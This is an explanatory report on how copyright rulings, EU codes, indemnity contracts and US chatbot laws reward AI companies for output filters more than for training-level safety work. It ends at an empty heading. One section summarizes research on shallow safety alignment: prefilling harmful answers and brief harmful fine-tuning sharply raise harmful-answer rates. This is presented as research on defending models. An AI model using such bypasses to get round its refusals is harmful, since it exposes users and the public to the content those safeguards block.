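# How legal safe harbors for output filters steer where AI companies invest in safety

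## Safe harbors, output filters and the other places to spend on safety

A safe harbor is a legal rule that shields a company from liability if it meets stated conditions. For AI companies, one possible condition is using an output filter, which is software outside the model that checks the model's output and blocks or changes it before the user sees it. Companies can also use training-level measures, which change the training data or process to alter what the model itself knows or tends to do. Both take money and skilled people's time. If the law rewards filters but little else, companies may invest more in filters than safety alone would justify.

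Copyright is one example. A language model trained on books may reproduce passages from them. Its developer can screen the answers for copied passages, or train the model so that it memorizes fewer of them. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a suit by three authors against the developer of the Claude models, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California assumed in its *Order on Fair Use* (2025) that the models had memorized the authors' books almost verbatim. It still held that the training was fair use, a defence that permits some copying without the owner's consent. It also pointed to the software Anthropic had placed between the model and users to keep infringing text from reaching them. The authors had not alleged that any such text reached users, so nobody tested the filter in court. The court had far less information about the training. Anthropic had resisted putting into the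 record which copies it used for training, and had withdrawn a spreadsheet showing the make-up of its data. That dispute was about which books Anthropic used, not about memorization, but it suggests how much harder training is to inspect.

Memorization here means that a model stores specific training text in a way that lets someone reproduce it. *The Files Are in the Computer* (Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024) limits the term to near-exact copies of a substantial portion of a particular work. Regurgitation is the output of memorized text, verbatim or nearly so, whatever the user intended. Cooper and Grimmelmann call it a symptom of memorization, which happens during training. An output filter can block regurgitation, but the memorized text stays in the model. This matters most for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run, because users can leave out the developer's filters.

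### What kind of rule a safe harbor is

Lawyers use the term "safe harbor" more often than legislators do. Davies (2020), in *Ebb and Flow in Safe Harbors*, found that the US Congress almost never uses it to label a provision, and that judges and agencies began applying it to legal rules in the 1950s. Even the internet's best-known safe harbors, the copyright provisions that protect online platforms, do not carry the name. Those provisions probably give AI developers little help. Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann (2023), in *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation*, point out that three of the four cover material that a user directs a platform to store or transmit, whereas a developer picks its own training data. The fourth covers search engines that send people to other sites. Most of the legal reward for AI output filters comes from fair use rulings, settlements and contracts, which can work like a safe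 harbor without being called one.

E-Verify, a federal service that US employers use to check whether a new hire may legally work, is an example of a safe harbor. Texas Law's *Safe Harbors Aren't Safe For All* (2025) explains that an employer that runs the check faces no penalty if the worker later turns out to be ineligible. Staying outside a safe harbor is not illegal, but a company that does so may have to supply other proof. A duty to filter is stricter, because a company that doesn't filter breaks the law even if no harm follows. Under a negligence standard, a court decides after the harm whether the company took reasonable care, and a filter is one piece of evidence among many. Full immunity protects the company whether or not it takes precautions. American internet law has long mixed these forms. Techdirt's *It's Time To Harmonize Service Provider Safe Harbor Rules* (2007) contrasted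 the copyright provisions, which demand a specific process, with the separate protection against libel claims, which requires no takedown procedure.

A safe harbor adds certainty to a vague standard. In the *Virginia Law Review*, Parchomovsky and Goldman proposed fixed minimum amounts of copying that would always count as fair use, while anyone who copied more could still rely on the ordinary standard. A company that meets a fixed condition knows it is protected, whereas spending the same sum on cleaner training data gives it an argument to make to a judge.

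In AI policy, "safe harbor" can also mean legal protection for outside researchers who test AI systems, which is separate from protection for companies that filter outputs. These researchers sometimes have to provoke behaviour that a company's terms forbid. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that developers can hinder useful safety research when they cut off suspected misusers.

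### Where the money can go

Developers can build safeguards into the model's parameters or put them around the finished model. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), a brief in a copyright suit by book authors, describes both kinds in unusual detail, though OpenAI wrote it in its own defense.

Developers can start with the training data. They can leave out material that might help with dangerous biology, such as virology papers, or remove duplicates, since a model is far more likely to memorize a passage that recurs. OpenAI says it began removing duplicates in 2019, when it was working on GPT-2. For GPT-3, it extended the search from exact matches to near-verbatim ones. Bengio and colleagues consider data filtering effective against some unwanted capabilities, and more effective for broad fields of knowledge than for narrow behaviours.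 Filtering is also expensive, and it makes mistakes on datasets this large.

A developer can then adjust pretraining, the long first phase in which the model learns to predict the next word across the whole collection. OpenAI describes going through all the data before repeating any excerpt, and using techniques that push the model towards general patterns rather than the quirks of single texts. These methods are imprecise because, as OpenAI observes, nothing in pretraining separates a common idiom or a public-domain speech from a much-quoted passage in a copyrighted novel. All of them appear often enough to look like ordinary language.

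Refusal training comes later and teaches the model to decline certain requests, usually without removing the underlying knowledge. OpenAI trained its models to recognize and refuse requests for copyrighted text, and says it improved the method through 2023 and 2024. Developers can also try "unlearning", further training meant to suppress a specific capability, but Bengio and colleagues report that current methods often fail to keep the capability suppressed and can damage other abilities.

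The remaining measures do not change the model. An input filter screens the user's request before the model answers, and an output filter screens the answer. OpenAI calls its output filter a fail-safe and built it on a Bloom filter, a compact data structure that tests whether a sequence probably belongs to a stored set. Checking every answer against trillions of words was infeasible, so the company ran internal tests to find the sequences the model was most likely to regurgitate and stored those. Monitoring after release covers logging, looking for patterns of misuse and closing accounts.

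| Measure | When the company can alter it | What an outsider can see |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing and cleaning data | Before training; later changes need a new run | Little, unless the company publishes it or a court orders disclosure |
| Training process | During the run | Little; outsiders can probe the finished model for memorized text |
| Refusal training | After pretraining, and again with each update | The refusals, but not how deep they go |
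| Input filter | At any time | Blocked requests, which can look like refusals by the model |
| Output filter | At any time | Blocked or cut-off answers, and sometimes logs from before and after |
| Monitoring | Continuously | Closed accounts and whatever the company reports |

Filters have an advantage in any legal dispute because lawsuits usually arrive after a model's release, when a company can add a filter far sooner than it can retrain. Leading models also cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop. The date a filter was introduced is useful evidence because it divides the output logs into before and after, which de-duplicating training data does not do. In March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million output logs from before it had a filter against regurgitation, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit*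 (2026).

Even so, seeing that a safeguard exists doesn't show how much it helps. OpenAI's expert found 14 cases of regurgitation from the authors' books in a sample drawn from 20 million ChatGPT conversations. That count reflects the combined effect of the data work, the training, the refusals and the filter, and an outsider cannot tell how much each contributed.

### Refusal training can be shallow too

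It would be easy to take filters for the surface fix and training for the deep one. Refusal training spoils that picture. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, compared two safety-trained chat models, from the Llama-2 and Gemma families, with the base models underneath them. They took harmful answers and measured, at each position $k$,

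$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{aligned}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k}) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k})\big).$$

Here $x$ is the request, $y_{<k}$ is the answer before position $k$, and the divergence measures how much the safety-trained model's probabilities for the next token (a word or part of a word) differ from the base model's. The gap was large over the first few tokens and much smaller afterwards, so safety training had mostly changed how answers begin.

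In the same experiments, the researchers made the Llama base model, which had no safety training, start its reply with "I apologize, but I cannot", and its rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1%. When they started the safety-trained models on a harmful answer, the chance that the models would continue it rose from near zero to over 50%. Six small steps of further training on 100 harmful examples raised the Llama chat model's harmful rate from 1.5% to 87.9%.

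These are small models from 2023 and 2024, so the figures are weak evidence about the best systems of late 2026. *ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes safety training in current models as shallow, though it relies on Qi and colleagues' work for that claim. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) suggests this happens because models generate each token based on the preceding text, so an answer that begins by complying tends to keep complying. Qi and colleagues made models more robust by training them on answers that start harmfully and then turn back to a refusal. *ShallowDefend* reports another approach, which spreads the effect of training across a stage of assessment before the model commits to an answer.

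Choosing between filters and training is separate from choosing between shallow and deep safeguards. An output filter that checks a whole answer may catch harmful text that a refusal lasting only a few words failed to stop. Moving money from shallow refusal training to such a filter might reduce safety only slightly, or even improve it. Moving money away from choosing training data could reduce safety more, since that work affects what the model knows.

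### Missed cases and false alarms

A filter can fail in two ways. A missed case is harmful or unlawful material that it lets through. A false alarm is lawful or harmless material that it stops, and over-blocking is the name for such removals or refusals in general. Kuamr, Birur and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch With Guardrails*, write the two rates as

$$P(\text{accept} \mid \text{harmful}) \quad\text{and}\quad P(\text{reject} \mid \text{safe}).$$

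Many filters give each answer a risk score and block any answer that scores above a threshold. Lowering the threshold blocks more harmful answers but also more harmless ones. Kumar and colleagues, who work for a company that sells such filters, hypothesize that every filter faces this kind of trade-off. For any one filter, the trade-off follows almost directly from moving the threshold, but a better filter can reduce both kinds of error.

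Because harmful answers are rare, a filter with a low error rate can still block far more harmless answers than harmful ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 answers in a million are harmful, and that a filter misses 10% of those and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest. It blocks 90 harmful answers, lets 10 through, and blocks 9,999 harmless ones. A legal test that counts only the harmful answers missed gives the company no reason to reduce the number of harmless answers blocked.

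Safe harbors in other fields have harmed people who fall outside them. Texas Law reports that some employers reject anyone E-Verify fails to confirm, including people whose names have been misspelled. *The Truth About Safe Harbors* (Morse, 2024) finds that such harm is especially likely where intermediaries apply the safe harbor, partly because intermediaries dislike risk and uncertainty. An AI company that filters the answers its users receive is in much the same position as these intermediaries.

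### What has to be true for the worry to be right

The worry that safe harbors pull safety work in the wrong direction is justified only if three claims are all true.

A safe harbor steers spending toward filters only if the law rewards filters more than other measures. The size of that reward depends on baseline liability, meaning what a company would expect to pay for harm without the safe harbor. A company that expects to pay almost nothing gains little from protection. Some legal pressure favours the output side. In the OpenAI litigation, the US government has urged the court to meet output problems with output-focused remedies, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *US Government Backs Fair Use for AI Training in OpenAI Copyright Litigation*. Other rules attach to training. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) points out that the computing thresholds in the EU's AI Act apply to training and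 do not cover later use. However, those thresholds measure how much computing went into a model, not what the model learned.

The reward also has to displace other safety work, which it doesn't do if companies pay for filters with new money. Evidence from Texas schools suggests that people drift towards a safe harbor even when nothing obliges them to. In 2004 the Texas Education Agency told school districts that keeping special education students at or below 8.5% of enrolment would not raise an audit flag, and over the next decade the statewide share fell from 11.7% to 8.6%. Enrolment in school districts is an imperfect guide to research budgets at AI laboratories, however, and OpenAI's account points the other way, since the company began de-duplicating in 2019, years before the authors sued. The displacement claim is the hardest of the three to check because few public figures show how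 any AI company divides its safety spending.

Finally, a safe harbor steers money badly only if filters alone protect less than the mix of measures they replace. The test is residual harm, the harm that still happens after all safety measures have worked or failed. Filters are not necessarily compliance theatre, the worst case, in which measures satisfy a rule without reducing the harm it targets. Bengio and colleagues rate content filters as very effective against accidental harm and misuse, though open to some attacks, and *Foundation Models and Fair Use* (2023) expected output filtering to lower the risk of copyright liability significantly without removing it. If a filter prevents more harm per dollar than the work it displaces, the law has steered the money well. The answer may vary by type of harm, because a filter can compare a copied passage with the original, while dangerous advice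 can come in any wording.

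## How copyright law rewards AI companies for filtering outputs

When a company trains a language model on books, it copies them whole. In *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2025), a case in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, thirteen authors sued Meta over its Llama models. Meta did not dispute that such copying infringes copyright unless a defence applies, but argued that its copying was fair use. Judges decide whether a use is fair by weighing four factors from the Copyright Act: the purpose and character of the use, the nature of the copied work, how much of it the defendant took, and the effect on the work's market. The company must prove that its use was fair. Its chances improve if it used the work for a new purpose, which lawyers call a transformative use, and worsen if its product can replace the original.

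In the US, a company that loses that defence could owe $750 to $30,000 for each infringed work, or up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful, and the owner doesn't have to prove any loss. At the minimum rate, damages for a million registered books would be $750 million. Filters aren't among the four factors, but judges have considered what an AI product shows its users when deciding whether the copying used to build it was fair.

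### How clean outputs help to excuse training

In *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC* (2025), Judge William Alsup counted the absence of infringing outputs in Anthropic's favor under three of the four fair use factors. On the purpose of the use, he compared Anthropic's filtering software to the limits on Google Books, which searched millions of scanned books but showed readers only short snippets. An appeals court had found that use fair in 2015, partly because the snippets were a poor substitute for the books. On the amount copied, he considered how much of each work the public could get from Claude, although copying entire works usually counts against a defendant. The plaintiffs had alleged no copied output. On market harm, they conceded that users had received neither exact copies nor infringing imitations. That left the harm from new works competing with theirs, and he held that copyright law does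 not protect authors from such competition. Only the nature of the works, which were all expressive, counted against Anthropic.

The filter itself was untested in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, and Judge Alsup relied on the absence of copied output. He said the authors could bring a different case if infringing text ever reached users. He did not have to decide whether text that a model generates and the filter then removes is an unlawful copy, and the law firm Wiggin and Dana pointed out that the authors had not challenged that text. Neither side raised the copies of books that Anthropic might have used to build the filter, although a filter needs some record of protected passages to recognize them.

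The filter did not help Anthropic with the most expensive part of the case. The company had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies of books for a permanent library, and Judge Alsup held that later using some of them for training did not excuse the downloading. In 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 per work, to settle the piracy claims. The settlement gives other developers a strong reason to acquire their data lawfully, but no particular reason to reduce memorization.

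Two days after the *Bartz* order, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta in *Kadrey*, where the evidence that helped Meta concerned how it had trained its models. The Llama models are open-weight, so Meta could not rely on a filter of its own. After pretraining, it had trained the models further to keep them from memorizing and outputting certain text. Meta's expert tested them with adversarial prompts designed to extract training text and could not get more than 50 tokens of the plaintiffs' books out of any model. The plaintiffs' expert got 50 tokens in 60% of tests from the Llama model most prone to regurgitation, but conceded that the model could not reproduce any significant percentage of the books.

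Judge Chhabria concluded that regurgitation on this scale did not threaten sales. He noted that Google Books had won even though users could see up to 16% of a book in scattered snippets. He added that a continuous block of that size would raise a different question.

Under both rulings, a company benefits from keeping protected text away from the public, whether by filtering or by training. That is a better rule than one that rewards filters alone. Still, a filter is usually quicker to add, and neither judge gave a company additional credit for reducing the amount of memorized text inside its model. The experts in *Kadrey* measured only what they could extract, so their results don't show whether Meta's training removed the text or just made it harder to reach.

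The US Copyright Office had given guardrails similar weight in May 2025, in a prepublication report on AI training. It wrote that copying whole works may count less against a developer whose model has effective limits on outputting protected material, and it counted both filters and training techniques as guardrails. It went further than Judge Alsup in saying that a model's parameters could themselves be infringing copies if the model had memorized substantial protected expression. The Office also saw weaker fair use arguments for some commercial uses, particularly where outputs replace existing works, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *SCOTUS Ruling Re-Opens the Door on the Copyright Office's AI Training Report*. The report does not bind courts, but a developer that followed it would want to reduce memorization as well as filter outputs.

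### Harms that a copying filter cannot prevent

Judge Chhabria said he was ruling on a poor record. He thought that training on copyrighted works without permission would be illegal in many circumstances, because people can use the resulting model to flood the market with works that compete with the originals, a harm he called market dilution. A filter that looks for copied sentences doesn't prevent this harm, since a machine-written romance novel can take sales from human authors without copying a sentence from any other book. The thirteen authors who sued lost because they had barely raised the market dilution argument and had no evidence for it. He expected later plaintiffs to win with it often.

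If other courts adopt the dilution theory, filters will be worth much less to AI companies. Judge Chhabria proposed comparing a model trained on copyrighted books with one trained without them, so a company could reduce its exposure only by paying for the books or leaving them out. Meta's head of generative AI had discussed spending up to $100 million on licences before the company turned to pirate libraries. Judge Alsup saw no more harm in competition from AI-generated works than in teaching schoolchildren to write well. Judge Chhabria called that analogy inapt because one person with a language model can produce countless competing works.

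The case against ROSS Intelligence, a legal research start-up, shows that a company can lose a copyright suit even when its product never outputs protected text. ROSS built a search engine that answered legal questions with passages from court opinions, which are free of copyright. A contractor wrote about 25,000 training memos that paired questions with passages from opinions. The contractor based many of the questions on headnotes, the short summaries of legal points that Thomson Reuters writes for its Westlaw service. ROSS advertised its product as a rival to Westlaw, and some law firms switched.

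In 2023 the trial judge had left parts of the dispute for a jury. He changed his mind in Bibas (2025), *Thomson Reuters Enter. Ctr. GmbH v. Ross Intel. Inc*, and rejected ROSS's fair use defence. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit reported that, under the third fair use factor, he counted it in ROSS's favour that the final outputs contained no headnotes. The fourth factor outweighed this because the product threatened Westlaw's business and the possible market for licensing its data. The US Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit upheld the decision on September 29, 2026. Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026) wrote in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* that ROSS had used the headnotes for a highly similar purpose and aimed to compete directly.

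ROSS's outputs already contained no headnote text, so no filter could have improved them in that respect. The case therefore limits how much legal protection clean outputs can provide, though it is unclear how far that limit extends. ROSS's tool did not generate new text, and for that reason Judge Alsup had considered the trial ruling a poor guide to *Bartz*. According to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*, the appeals court stressed the same point, but copyright lawyers expect litigants to test the reasoning in generative AI cases almost immediately. Madigan (2026) gave the rightsholders' view for the Copyright Alliance in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) criticized the decision as a disservice to fair use. The decision does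 not bind the courts in New York and California that are hearing the OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta cases.

### Disputes that filters narrowed

Filters can also help a company before any judge rules on fair use. Concord, Universal and other music publishers sued Anthropic in 2023 because Claude had reproduced song lyrics. They asked for a preliminary injunction, a temporary order while the case continues, covering both Claude's outputs and Anthropic's training data. In January 2025 the two sides resolved the part of the request about outputs by agreeing that Anthropic would keep its existing guardrails, apply them to new models, and investigate failures the publishers reported.

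The agreement did not settle the dispute over training, so the publishers kept asking for an order against training on their lyrics. In March 2025 Judge Eumi Lee refused it because they had not shown that waiting for a final judgment would cause irreparable harm. Anthropic had removed half of an urgent motion just by promising to maintain safeguards it already had, although the underlying claims survived and the company still faced damages if it lost.

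Getty Images' suit against Stability AI in London gives weaker support. In June 2025, during the trial, Getty dropped its claim that images from the Stable Diffusion generator infringed its copyright. Stability had already blocked the prompts that produced the images in question, so a court order against those images would have added little. The block was an input filter, which screened requests before the model ran. Getty also dropped its claim about training, but that was because it lacked evidence that the training had happened in the United Kingdom.

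### When the model itself counts as a copy

Getty's remaining copyright claim was that Stable Diffusion was itself an "infringing copy" that Stability had brought into the UK. On November 4, 2025, Mrs Justice Joanna Smith rejected this claim because the model's parameters did not store or reproduce Getty's photographs.

A week later, the Munich Regional Court reached the opposite result on different facts. GEMA, the German society that collects royalties for songwriters, had sued OpenAI because ChatGPT produced the lyrics of nine well-known songs in response to simple requests. The court held that the lyrics memorized in the models were reproductions under copyright law, even though they existed only as numerical parameters. German law allows copying for text and data mining, but the court held that this exception covers copies made for analysis, not lyrics kept in the finished model. It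 also held OpenAI, rather than its users, responsible for the lyrics in ChatGPT's outputs. OpenAI disagreed with the ruling and could appeal.

The Munich approach rewards work on the model. A filter could stop ChatGPT from displaying a song's lyrics, but the copy in the parameters would remain and would still infringe. To be safe, the developer would have to license the lyrics, leave them out of the training data or train in a way that prevents memorization. *Bartz* gives developers less reason to do that work, because Judge Alsup reasoned that if training required copies inside the model, those copies served the same transformative purpose as the training.

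The German rule may be less effective in practice because filters can hide evidence of memorization. The court compared the original lyrics with ChatGPT's answers and inferred that the models had memorized the lyrics. If a filter had blocked all of those answers, GEMA would have had much more trouble showing what the models contained. So even a rule against memorization can reward filtering, unless copyright owners can get access to the unfiltered model.

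### Who answers for a user's request

Users request many of the infringing outputs that AI models produce. If the user is the one who infringes, the AI company may still face contributory liability, which holds one party responsible for helping another infringe. The US Supreme Court narrowed that doctrine on March 25, 2026, in *Cox Communications v. Sony Music Entertainment*. Record companies had sued Cox, an internet provider, for continuing to serve customers it knew were sharing pirated music, and a jury had awarded them $1 billion in 2019. The Supreme Court ruled for Cox, holding that a provider is not liable merely because it knows about a customer's infringement. The provider must have intended its service to be used for infringement, which requires that it either encouraged infringement or tailored the service to it.

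In April 2025, before *Cox*, Judge Sidney Stein allowed contributory claims against OpenAI to proceed in New York, on the theory that the company knew or had reason to know that its users were infringing. After *Cox*, a plaintiff needs evidence of intent, which is hard to find for a general-purpose chatbot. *Cox* therefore lowers AI developers' baseline liability for users' infringing outputs, which makes any protection against that liability less valuable. It also gives internet providers less reason to meet the conditions of the older copyright safe harbor for online platforms.

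Filters still have some value as evidence of a company's intent. In *MGM v. Grokster* (2005), the Supreme Court treated a file-sharing company's failure to develop filtering tools as further evidence that it meant to profit from piracy. The Court warned that this failure would not prove intent by itself. An AI company can cite its filter as evidence that it did not mean to profit from infringement.

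*Cox* does not help a company that makes the infringing copy itself, because direct infringement requires no intent. Claims over copying books for training are of this kind. US law is less settled on whether a company also infringes directly when its model generates a copied passage at a user's request, but the Munich court readily attributed the lyrics to OpenAI. The decision in *Cox* also did not change vicarious liability, a separate doctrine that depends on the power to control an infringer and a financial gain from the infringement. *Cox* therefore weakens one legal reason to filter outputs but does not change the larger risk, which is the training claim.

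### The decision pending against OpenAI

The US government wants courts to judge AI training separately from outputs. On September 1, 2026, the Justice Department filed a statement in the consolidated copyright cases against OpenAI, and The Intercept published it as *Intercept Copyright Lawsuit* (2026). The department argued that fair use requires a judge to examine each use of a work on its own. It said that training reveals nothing to the public, so a model's possible later outputs have no bearing on whether the training was fair. It accepted that an output might not be transformative if the model reconstructs an original work, and suggested that courts assess such outputs case by case.

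If Judge Stein accepts this argument, filters will lose one of their main legal uses. In *Bartz*, the absence of infringing outputs helped justify the training. Under the department's theory, the training would be fair even if the model had no filter, and a filter would help only with claims over particular outputs and possibly with remedies. The department argued that a "tiny sliver" of reconstructed text could not justify a remedy that reaches training, and it noted OpenAI's statement that it had taken steps to prevent substantial reproduction. A developer would then have little copyright reason to reduce memorization beyond what it needed to keep copied passages from users.

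The department also argued against the dilution theory. It said that Judge Chhabria had treated training and outputs as a single use and had ignored the requirement that an infringing work be substantially similar to the original. It also said that the Copyright Office's support for the theory deserved no deference. Insurance Journal's *US Government Backs OpenAI in New York Times Copyright Case* (2026) pointed out that the filing is advisory and has no legal weight. ROSS cited the filing to the Third Circuit. Thomson Reuters disputed its relevance, according to Law360's *Thomson Reuters Says DOJ AI Stance Doesn't Back Ross*, and ROSS lost soon afterwards.

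In *The Open Questions in US Generative AI Copyright Litigation* (2026), Cleary Gottlieb expected the New York court to reach summary judgment, a ruling without a trial, in August 2026, but the decision is still pending. It could matter more for filters than *Bartz* or *Kadrey* did, because the New York Times alleges that OpenAI's models can generate portions of its articles. That is close to the kind of case Judge Alsup said he was not deciding in *Bartz*. If copied output does affect whether training is fair use, Judge Stein may have to say how much of it a company can let through before it loses that defence. Developers, who now know only that it helps to have no proven regurgitation, would then know how good a filter has to be.

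### From overfitting to outputs in the EU code

European regulators first considered a rule aimed at the model but settled on one aimed at its outputs. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they meet duties under the AI Act, including the duty to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. Early drafts from late 2024 asked companies to make reasonable efforts to prevent overfitting, which happens when a model fits its training examples so closely that it reproduces them instead of learning general patterns.

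Overfitting was an awkward target because engineers usually detect it by comparing a model's performance on its training data and on new text, and a model can do well on that comparison while still memorizing particular passages. Technology trade groups also complained that the drafts demanded more than the AI Act did. The March 2025 draft dropped the term "overfitting" and called on companies to limit memorization that leads a model to produce infringing outputs repeatedly. The final measure does not mention memorization and calls for "appropriate and proportionate technical safeguards" to prevent models from generating outputs that unlawfully reproduce protected training content. Signatories must also prohibit infringing uses in their terms or, for open-source models, warn users against them in the documentation.

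The final version is easier to check, since anyone with access to a model can prompt it for protected text. But it also lets a company rely on a filter and do nothing about what the model has stored. Two features weaken that incentive somewhat. The measure applies even when a developer supplies its model to another business, which may not run the developer's filter. It also covers what models generate, so a strict regulator could argue that filtering text after the model has generated it is too late. Rightsholder groups criticized the final package as too weak. Signing the code does not protect a company from copyright suits, so it helps only in dealings with the regulator.

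### Contracts that require the filter

The most explicit rewards for filtering are in contracts. Businesses that buy AI services worry that copyright owners will sue them over a model's output, and several vendors have promised to cover the cost, which is called an indemnity. Microsoft announced one for its Copilot products in September 2023, on condition that customers used the products' built-in guardrails and content filters. OpenAI followed in November 2023 with Copyright Shield, and its terms excluded customers who had disabled or ignored its filtering and safety features. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, tied protection for its coding assistant to a setting that blocks suggestions matching public code.

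These clauses work like a safe harbor, except that a private company sets the condition. A customer who switches the filter off breaks no law but takes on the legal risk, so the customer has a reason to leave it on even when it blocks harmless material, such as a few lines of code that any programmer would write the same way. Blocking harmless material does the vendor little harm unless customers complain or leave.

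The vendor itself has reason to invest in training as well as filters. Once it has promised to pay, it bears the cost of copied text that gets past an active filter, so it can save money by training models that memorize less. The contracts mention only filters because customers can control those but cannot retrain the model. A clause requiring the filter is therefore little evidence of how much the vendor spends on training.

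## What AI safety and chatbot laws accept in exchange for protection

AI companies also face lawsuits unrelated to copyright. NPR's *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (2026) counted at least 75 US cases over alleged harm from chatbots, many of them involving children. Legislators have responded with rules that spare a company from liability or penalties if it meets certain conditions. Some rules require the company to publish documents, and others require it to follow a recognised way of managing risk. Chatbot laws mostly require a protocol for catching harmful conversations, while China requires services to reach set scores in tests.

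Few AI safety and chatbot laws offer a true safe harbor. Most chatbot laws impose duties, so a company that complies avoids a penalty under that law but can still be sued under another. Duties can steer spending too, because companies have reason to look for the cheapest way to comply.

### Immunity for published documents

Two US bills explicitly offer immunity, and neither requires a filter in return. One is the *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025*, or RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced. Its immunity would cover errors that an AI product makes while a licensed professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, is using it to serve a client. To qualify, the developer would have to publish two documents before release and keep them current. A model card would describe the sources of the training data, the evaluations, the product's limitations and the safeguards against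 errors. A model specification would contain the instructions that shape the product's behaviour, including the hidden system prompt, any constitution used in training, and the guidance for people who rate the model's answers. The developer could redact only trade secrets unrelated to safety, and would have to give a written reason for each redaction.

Outsiders would learn far more about training from these documents than they usually can, but the developer would not have to change anything. If it discovered a serious new way the product fails, it would have 30 days to update the documents but would not have to fix the problem. Because the 30 days start at discovery, a developer that tests less would have less to disclose. The immunity would cover even errors whose harm a reasonable developer could have foreseen, unless the developer was reckless or committed wilful misconduct. Publication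 could still improve safety if professionals read the documents and avoided weak products. The bill was meant to take effect on December 1, 2025, but Congress has not passed it.

The other bill, Illinois SB 3444, would protect developers of the most advanced AI models, called frontier models, from liability for "critical harms" such as 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. According to the Illinois General Assembly's *AI Model Safety* (2026), the developer must not have caused the harm intentionally or recklessly, and must have published a safety and security protocol and a transparency report. California's SB 53 has required similar documents from the largest developers since January 2026, without giving them immunity. A developer that already complied in California could therefore have qualified in Illinois at little extra cost, and the public would have received very little new safety work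 in return for giving up its claims.

Filters could still matter under both bills because of the exception for recklessness. A developer that released a model able to help with weapons, and screened nothing, would struggle to argue that it had been careful. But neither bill specifies how effective a safeguard has to be. SB 3444 stalled on May 22, 2026, its latest deadline, when the Illinois Senate sent it back to the Assignments Committee.

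### Credit for managing risk

Colorado's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to use "reasonable care" to protect people from discrimination by algorithms. To that end, the act mandates risk management programs and impact assessments, according to *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026). As of March 2026, Colorado had delayed these provisions until at least June.

Texas has something closer to a safe harbor. Its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, bans a short list of intentional misuses, such as building a system to incite self-harm. A company has a defence if it finds its own violation through adversarial testing. Finding it through internal review also counts if the company substantially follows a recognised framework, such as the one from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST's guidance covers training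 data as well as filters, but companies can choose among its suggestions, so a company could follow it while working mostly on outputs.

The safety and security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice is more demanding. It applies to the most capable general-purpose models. Signatories agree to decide in advance how much risk they will accept, evaluate their models against that standard, and report to the EU's AI Office. The chapter lists possible safeguards, including cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, and filtering inputs and outputs. Developers may choose among them, but the safeguards have to withstand deliberate attacks, so a weak filter should not qualify even if it seems adequate in theory.

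The chapter also calls for giving evaluators access, where appropriate, to a version of the model with the fewest safeguards. Such access addresses a problem in the Munich song lyrics case, where a filter could have hidden what the model had memorized. As with the copyright chapter, signing helps a company only in its dealings with the regulator. Companies can sign one chapter without the other, and Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter.

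### Crisis protocols in chatbot laws

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, became the model for chatbot bills in several other states. It covers companion chatbots, which can sustain a humanlike relationship with a user. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Companion chatbots* (2026) sets out its terms. An operator must have a protocol to prevent the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm, publish details of the protocol on its website, and refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must remind them at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human, and take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or telling the minor to engage in sexual conduct. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or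 $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

An operator could meet much of this by training the model to respond well to someone in distress. It would be quicker to add software that scans messages for signs of suicidal thoughts and displays a hotline number, and the software is also easier to describe on a website. A court can check whether the number appeared, but it would find it much harder to establish whether the model behaved well over months of conversation.

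*Chatbot laws* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) points out that state chatbot laws place the duties on whoever offers the chatbot to the public, whichever underlying model it uses. Many of these operators have little choice about where to invest in safety. A small company that rents a model can filter its answers and write instructions for it, but usually cannot choose its training data. Such a company has no training budget for the law to divert, so the worry that these laws draw money away from training applies mainly to companies such as OpenAI and Google, which train models and also run chatbots.

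By August 2026, 15 states had enacted chatbot laws, according to the *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026). The tracker sorts the laws' provisions into categories such as disclosures, prohibited content, testing, and harm detection. Its only category about training covers which data companies may use to train their models further, and no category covers what a model has learned.

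Crisis referrals can also be unreliable. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It's Time for Accountability* (2026) cites an October 2026 assessment of ChatGPT for Teens by Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group. In conversations about suicide and self-harm, the product did not reliably recommend a hotline or a professional, although OpenAI had intended it to have stronger safeguards. Americans for Responsible Innovation is campaigning for stricter law, and one assessment is limited evidence about chatbots in general. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Chatbots as Companions* (2026) notes that much of what is known about people's interactions with chatbots comes from short studies or from the companies. This evidence is a poor basis for judging whether crisis protocols save lives.

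### California's second attempt

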